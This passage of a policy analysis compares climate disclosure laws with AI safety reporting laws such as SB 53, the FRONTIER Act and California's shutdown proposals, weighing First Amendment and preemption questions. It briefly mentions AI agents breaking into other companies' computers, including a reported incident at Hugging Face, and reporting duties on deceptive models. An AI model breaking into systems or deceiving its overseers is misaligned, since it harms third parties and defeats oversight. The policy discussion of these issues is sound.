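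California also said it wanted to stop companies from misleading the public about their environmental records. An article in the National Law Review says the court accepted this interest, while Morrison Foerster reports that the court rejected it for lack of evidence. Morrison Foerster is probably right, because it gives the court's reasons: the record did not show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people, and a company that advertises itself as green while lobbying against climate laws is not necessarily misleading anyone.

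### Why Scope 3 and climate risk reports probably fail

The majority considered Scope 3 reports too far removed from a company's own operations and finances to be commercial speech, because they describe what suppliers and customers do. It therefore applied strict scrutiny.

The supermarket would have to collect figures from its dairy farms or use industry averages. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling the report when California could instead encourage voluntary reporting or publish its own estimates. It also found the report's link to investment decisions too remote and saw no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

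The point about accuracy is strong, since an average per litre of milk can't be used to judge a particular farm. The point about investors is weaker, because the ISSB, which writes its standards for investors, requires Scope 3 figures wherever they are material. If a carbon tax made milk much more expensive, the supermarket's profits could fall even though it doesn't own the cows.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, called it "absurd" that a company could contract out its emissions and disclaim responsibility for them. Carbon accounting firms estimate that Scope 3 makes up 70 to 90 per cent of the average company's emissions, according to California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026). If so, the part of SB 253 still in force covers only 10 to 30 per cent of those emissions.

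SB 261 failed for a different reason. Its reports concern the company itself, but they require the company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence its plans. The majority saw these as subjective judgements on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state prescribes.

Usefulness to investors was not enough to make a report commercial speech, even though an investor might well learn more from the power company's discussion of a future carbon price than from the number of tons its gas plant emits. The TCFD template that SB 261 adopted consists largely of this kind of discussion.

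Federal securities law also makes listed companies describe their main business risks, which requires prediction. A defender of SB 261 could therefore ask why climate risks should be treated differently. The majority's answer depends heavily on its view that climate policy is politically contested.

The court said that California had alternatives to SB 261, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure. The state could also regulate emissions directly. An emissions limit would cost the power company far more than a report would, but it can be easier to defend under the First Amendment because it would not force the company to say anything.

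### The dissent and what is still undecided

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws completely. In his view, a company's emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to the National Law Review. Some investors would also like to know which politicians a chief executive supports, but few people would call a compelled answer commercial speech. The majority can reply that it approved only the required disclosure of standardized facts about a company's own operations. The objection still has force, because disclosing emissions or political donations does not propose a sale.

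The district court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, that is, whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If not, companies may not have to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions either.

SB 253 has a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. California courts also ask whether the remaining text works by itself and whether the legislature would have passed it. The first round of reporting supports California, since companies filed Scope 1 and 2 figures without Scope 3 figures. The Chamber could answer that the legislature wanted a full account of emissions. Each side could cite Wiener, who called the remaining data both "useful" and "not complete".

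Either side had until 23 November to request a rehearing, unless it got an extension. The Climate Litigation Database listed no request as of 18 November, and on 23 November The Dispute Index still described a rehearing as only a possibility. The losing side could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

### Three disputes closer to AI

The business groups could draw on an earlier success by X Corp., which owns the social network X. A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counted at least 161 separate disclosures in the original act.

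In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment. It accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but said the company's opinions about those terms and its reasons for them were "different in character and kind". The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) reproduces the passage. Even a company that chose not to define hate speech would have had to say so. Bennett, who dissented in the climate case, joined the opinion. X did not appeal a separate requirement to publish its terms of service, so that requirement stayed in force.

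California had more favorable rulings to cite by the time xAI challenged its law on training data. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report to the state on their prices, including what contributed to an increase. Companies must therefore report more than a number, but the explanation concerns their own product and its price.

California's training data law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their models. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator could learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but that the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. xAI argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. California says the law serves "an important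 governmental interest" in giving the public this information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block California's AI disclosure law, and the company appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited the drug price and climate rulings, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The hearing is only weak evidence of how the court will rule, because judges sometimes question the side they later support.

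If California wins, the ruling will help it defend the factual parts of SB 53. It may not help much with the parts that require a developer to judge how dangerous its model is, because a developer can say where it got its data without making that judgment.

### How SB 53 might fare

None of these rulings was about SB 53, so applying them to it is legal analysis rather than settled law.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest comparison | How it might fare |
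|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a released model | Scope 1 and 2 figures | Probably valid |
| Report critical safety incidents | Scope 1 and 2 figures, except where the developer has to judge how far risk has risen | Probably valid for the facts |
| Summarize risk assessments and their results | Scope 1 and 2 figures for test scores; SB 261 for conclusions about risk | Uncertain |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | SB 261, but confidential | Uncertain |
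| Publish a safety framework | X's content policies or Oregon's drug price reports | Most open to challenge |
| Justify changes to the framework | The reasons for X's content policies | Open to challenge |

The duty to report incidents should be among the easiest to defend. If a developer's AI agents broke into another company's computers, the developer would be reporting an event in its own operations. The rule on deceptive models is harder to defend, because the developer first has to decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A court could uphold the duty to describe what happened but doubt that the developer can be made to assess the risk.

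A risk assessment contains both measurements and judgements. Astra's score on the virology test is a measurement, even though it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology is a judgement about what experts might do with the model. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment as well as the results, so developers have to publish their conclusions too.

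An opponent could compare the framework SB 53 requires with X's reports under AB 587. Social media companies had to report how they defined hate speech, and AI developers have to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that thinks warnings of AI catastrophe are exaggerated still has to write about catastrophic risk, under headings chosen by the legislature. It also has to give reasons for any material change to the framework, and the court in *X Corp.* treated a company's reasons for its policies differently from the policies themselves.

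California could answer that a framework describes the company's own product and what the company does to keep it safe. SB 261 requires the power company to predict what governments and courts might do to its business, while SB 53 requires an AI developer to explain how it tests its model and when it would add a filter. The SB 53 requirement is closer to having a machine manufacturer describe its safety checks. The Oregon ruling supports this argument because drug companies had to explain their own decisions about their own products.

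This seems to be the better argument for most of the framework. Whether a filter blocks requests for help with a biological weapon is a technical question, even if people disagree about how much danger AI poses. The developer also chooses its own thresholds, so California is not forcing it to adopt the state's view. But a model's answers may count as speech, and if they do, a policy on which answers to block starts to resemble a social network's content policy.

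Another Ninth Circuit ruling from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, could help either side. A California law made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny even though businesses had to give the assessments only to the state, in confidence, so SB 53's confidential summaries of internal use could face the same scrutiny. But the court objected mainly to making businesses judge the harm from other people's speech, and it suggested that a duty to report other risks from a service might not raise the same problem. A model's ability to attack a power grid is arguably one of those other risks.

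California may also need a different explanation of why SB 53 reports count as commercial speech. The majority in the climate case relied on investors, whereas SB 53's findings focus on informing the government and the public. The state could point to customers instead, because a transparency report describes a model that people can buy access to and so relates more closely to a product than a company's total emissions do. That argument does not work for models that a developer uses only internally.

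### If a court applied strict scrutiny

SB 53 would have a better chance than SB 261 even under the hardest test. Preventing an incident that could kill or injure more than 50 people is almost certainly a compelling interest. California could argue that voluntary publication had already failed, citing the legislature's finding that some developers did not report consistently. The state also needs the model or the developer's tests to estimate a model's abilities, whereas it might estimate a dairy farm's emissions from public data.

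California's defense of AI reporting would be weakest on evidence. The Ninth Circuit wanted proof that Scope 3 reports and climate risk reports reduce emissions, and California had none that satisfied the court. No study yet shows that AI reporting prevents catastrophes, so California would do better to argue that the reports serve their purpose by informing officials, who can then decide whether to act.

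The developers might argue that the state should regulate dangerous models directly. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have done more of this. A company that defeated SB 53 with this argument could therefore end up with a law it likes much less.

If a court blocked the duty to publish a safety framework, the rule that developers must follow their frameworks would also be weaker, because the state could no longer make a company publish one. The state could still act against a company that misled customers about its safeguards. California has made that accusation against OpenAI under older laws.

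The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which could rule differently. A court may first face the question when California sues a developer for breaking its own framework and the developer raises a First Amendment defense.

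## How reporting laws are narrowed, delayed or overridden

A court can block a reporting law only if someone sues and has a good legal argument, but politicians can change the law or stop defending it. Since 2025 the EU has narrowed its main climate reporting law, and American regulators have abandoned a federal rule that never took effect. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws.

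### How the EU cut the CSRD

The European Commission proposed the cuts on 26 February 2025, when the first companies were only beginning to publish reports under the CSRD. It put them in a package called the Omnibus, which amended several sustainability laws. The Commission justified the cuts mainly on grounds of competitiveness. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had listed sustainability reporting among the burdens on European companies, and the Commission estimated that its proposals would save businesses about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs.

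The Commission had expected about 50,000 companies to report, and the Omnibus exempted roughly 80 per cent of them, according to Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026). If the whole saving came from those 40,000 companies, it would average about €160,000 each. The true average is lower because part of the saving came from changes to other laws. For the tannery in the earlier example, even €160,000 is only about a quarter of one per cent of its €60 million in sales.

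The EU delayed the CSRD before narrowing it. In April 2025 the European Parliament voted to give the second group of companies two more years, moving their first reports from 2026 to 2028. This spared thousands of companies from preparing reports under a law that might soon exempt them. It also meant that few companies had anything to lose when the cuts came. Negotiators agreed on the cuts on 9 December 2025 (JD Supra, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*). The final directive took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the CSRD changes into national law (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026).

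Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* describes the old size test, whose financial limits had already risen with inflation. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports that the EU also dropped its plan for separate industry standards and gave companies wider rights to withhold information.

| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies that must report | Those above two of three limits: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet; also smaller listed companies except the smallest | Those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
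| Foreign groups | Over €150 million of EU turnover | Over €450 million of EU turnover |
| Second group's first reports | 2026 | 2028 |
| Assurance | Limited, with a later move to reasonable | Limited only |
| Industry standards | Planned | Dropped |

The old test covered companies that exceeded at least two of three limits, while the new one covers only those that exceed both its turnover and employee limits. A fuel trader with €5 billion in turnover and 300 employees therefore no longer has to report, however much its products pollute. The EU's governments and Parliament exempted more companies than the Commission had proposed, because they set a much higher financial limit. On the Commission's original estimate, about 10,000 companies would still have to report. That is slightly fewer than the 11,000 covered by the 2014 directive, which the CSRD replaced partly because it covered too few.

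The remaining companies also have less to report. EFRAG's draft of the revised standards, sent to the Commission in December 2025, cut by 61 per cent the number of data points that a company must report if they are material. Member states can also excuse companies in the first group from reporting on 2025 and 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now*. A company could therefore publish a single CSRD report and then stop, leaving readers unable to see whether anything had changed.

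In February 2025, investor associations urged the Commission to leave the core of the CSRD intact. In May, the ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, warned that the cuts would make it harder to assess climate risks in the financial system. It suggested that companies with 500 to 1,000 employees keep reporting, but under a simpler standard. The EU didn't adopt the suggestion.

The ECB had a good point, because banks lend heavily to medium-sized companies. The tannery's bank still needs to know whether the river might flood the factory. Without a published report, it has to ask the tannery, and so do the insurer and customers. Companies complained about such repeated questionnaires before the CSRD. The Omnibus is meant to prevent them by limiting what reporting companies can demand from suppliers with up to 1,000 employees, one of the aims described in Regulation Tomorrow's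 *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). This spares the tannery some work but leaves larger companies with less information for their own reports.

### The American federal climate rule

The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024, with three Democratic commissioners in favor and two Republicans against. It had received more than 24,000 comments in two years, according to AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). Under the rule, listed companies would have had to describe their material climate risks and how they managed them. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* explains that larger companies would also have had to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if material, and get an outside opinion on the figures. The SEC had already left Scope 3 emissions out of the rule.

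Business groups and Republican state officials sued at once. In a statement on the case, the SEC (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

- On 4 April 2024 it suspended the rule until the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit could decide the case.
- On 27 March 2025, after President Trump had taken office and the commission's leadership had changed, it voted to stop defending the rule.
- On 12 September 2025 the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again.
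- On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the whole rule.

The court refused to settle the matter for the SEC, so repealing the rule required the same public process the SEC had used to adopt it. The comment period on the proposed repeal closed on 3 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026). Until the SEC votes on a final repeal, the rule still exists but is suspended. At the time of the proposal, the commission had three Republican members and no Democrats.

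The SEC argues that the rule costs more than its information is worth to investors, and that the agency never had the authority to adopt it. The claim about authority could do more lasting damage, because even if a future commission weighed costs and benefits differently, opponents of any new climate rule could quote the SEC's statement that it lacked the power. Repeal may itself end up in court. Investor advocates have questioned whether the reversal is legal, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

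The SEC's general rules still require companies to disclose material climate matters. But companies largely decide for themselves what is material and how to describe it, so investors lose the common format.

The EU needed a year of negotiation and the consent of both its Parliament and its member governments to cut the CSRD. The SEC stopped its rule without a vote in Congress. California's SB 253 covers many of the same companies as the SEC rule, and its Scope 1 and 2 requirements have outlasted that rule so far. However, a change in Washington was never likely to save the parts that the Ninth Circuit found unconstitutional.

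### Attempts to override state AI laws

No federal official can repeal SB 53. Federal law can displace state law (preemption), but overriding state AI laws broadly would normally take an act of Congress.

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

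President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with laws the administration considers "onerous" would lose some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and later moves, including a statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026, in which the commission argued that existing federal rules override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

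EPIC may well be right, but federal pressure can weaken a state law even if no court endorses it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

Utah is a closer parallel to SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill that used the same compute threshold as California's law and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia plans to bring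 it back in 2027. This kind of pressure seems to work best on states governed by the president's party, but California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors.

In March the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it saw as too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said 50 different sets of state rules threatened America's lead in the AI race.

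The industry association CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and is of little use for judging frontier safety laws, because nearly all of the 131 state AI bills that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 regulated something else. A state law on automated decisions might make a hospital more cautious about using AI, but a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework gives the hospital no reason to be.

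### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different bargain to Congress. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and undergo an outside audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze.

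The pair then split the draft into separate bills, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill stricter than SB 53 in several ways.

The bill would use the same compute threshold as the states but define a large developer mainly by how much it spends on AI. A company with only $50 million in revenue would qualify if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with $60 million in sales that has spent $2 billion on training would have the heavier duties of a large developer, whereas SB 53 treats it as a small one. The bill would also require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt.

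Under the bill, an official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could prevent the vague wording that California's SB 53 probably allows. All large developers would need a yearly audit of their compliance. The largest would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge continuously whether their safeguards were good enough. Breaking these duties could bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the developer in the earlier example left its biological weapons filter off for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

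In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could be read as protecting existing laws. If Congress passed that wording, a court would probably have to decide what survived.

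On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She also plans to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

Such a rule would be hard to apply. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and covered every loss of control, while a state law gave them 72 hours but covered only incidents that injured someone. The state law would be more protective on time but less protective on scope, so somebody would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

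Trahan's new version would also give companies less of what they want, because developers could face a federal law and several stricter state laws at once. At a debate on 1 December reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, asked for a harmonized national approach. Fiefia defended the states' freedom to react quickly, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, even though he wrote a state bill on the subject.

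The bill had not reached a floor vote by the start of December, and it will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes for most bills, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law that weakens SB 53 therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025, as does a law that Trump dislikes.

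### A voluntary accord and a delay in Europe

The White House has also offered companies an alternative to legislation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, which many signatories failed to meet on time. It may still prepare companies for the audits that Illinois will require, but a company could also cite it as a reason for Congress not to act.

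The EU has relaxed some of its AI rules, but so far not those for the most advanced models. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

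The duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, stayed on schedule, as did the Commission's power to enforce them. For these duties, the Code of Practice already served as a working substitute for the missing standards. The duties also apply to far fewer companies than the high-risk rules, which cover businesses across many industries.

### Pressure for stricter AI rules

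In 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules. Anthropic supported the bill, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). On 9 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Such rules could still displace stricter state ones, but asking for mandatory rules is a larger commitment than saying uniform ones would be better, as OpenAI did in 2025.

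On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws, including a way to shut down dangerous models. He had vetoed a similar requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later.

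The table compares its main proposals with the current law and the federal bill. The comparison is based on Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for safety | The developer writes its own, within a list of topics | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks | Baseline standards set by the state |
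| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit; continuous assessment of the largest developers | Licensed auditors through training, development and release |
| Incident reports | Four kinds, within 15 days | Four kinds, including thefts that hurt nobody | More kinds; 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Emergency powers | None | Commerce Secretary can restrict or suspend a model | State can order an immediate shutdown |
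| AI that designs AI | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Reports on risks from internal use | State can limit it; developers disclose the computing power they use for it |

A shutdown order under California's proposal would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Officials would therefore need to understand a model well enough to judge it within hours, but California's current law gives them few of the test results needed to do so.

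Several proposals respond to weaknesses in existing audit laws. Auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings, while Illinois guarantees officials only a redacted report. The experts also suggest that California consider assigning auditors to developers itself, one of the changes tested in the Gujarat experiment. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them.

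None of this is law. Legislators return on 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Congress could block most of the plan. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar California from adding audit and reporting duties for developers, but Trahan's revised version would probably allow them.

### What made climate rules easy to cut

The CSRD covered tens of thousands of companies, many of them medium-sized businesses with no sustainability staff. Politicians could sympathize with these businesses and exempt them while still covering the largest polluters. The state AI laws put their heaviest duties on a few very large developers. SB 53's main duties apply to almost no small businesses, so exempting them would change little. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, likewise said that the bill covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon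 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Having few companies is also a drawback, because five developers can agree on a lobbying position much more easily than 50,000 European companies can. Each developer has more money to spend on lobbying and can threaten to withhold a product that millions of people use.

Reporting is cheap for companies of this size. If complying with all three state laws cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.025 per cent for one with $20 billion. Delays would cost far more. A developer might lose months to its competitors if a state could stop a release or limit the use of AI in research, so the California proposals are likely to meet much stronger resistance than SB 53 did.

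Climate rules were also slow to start. The SEC could abandon its rule without depriving investors of reports they already received, because no company had yet filed one under it. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and the largest developers have already published their frameworks. Repealing the law now would save those developers little work and would look like an attempt to hide something.

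The newer audit requirements are more vulnerable to delay and repeal. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, and California's registry of auditors opens in 2029. Opponents can seek a delay by arguing that there are too few qualified auditors or no agreed standards, much as the Commission did with the high-risk rules. A delay would give them time to seek repeal.

In both fields, governments have argued that regulation makes their companies less competitive. European governments worried about competition from American and Chinese companies when they cut the CSRD, and the White House worries about competition from China when it opposes state AI laws. The argument may be stronger for AI, where a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. But so far the state laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report accidents, which is unlikely to make anyone lose a lead.

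For now, the AI laws have more public support than the CSRD had. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their vote in November 2026. The year's break-ins gave people a concrete reason to want more reporting, while few voters had reason to notice the CSRD. That support could fade if 2027 passes without a serious incident. The Commission proposed to cut the CSRD just over two years after the EU adopted it, and Illinois's first audits will begin about 18 months after its governor signed the law.
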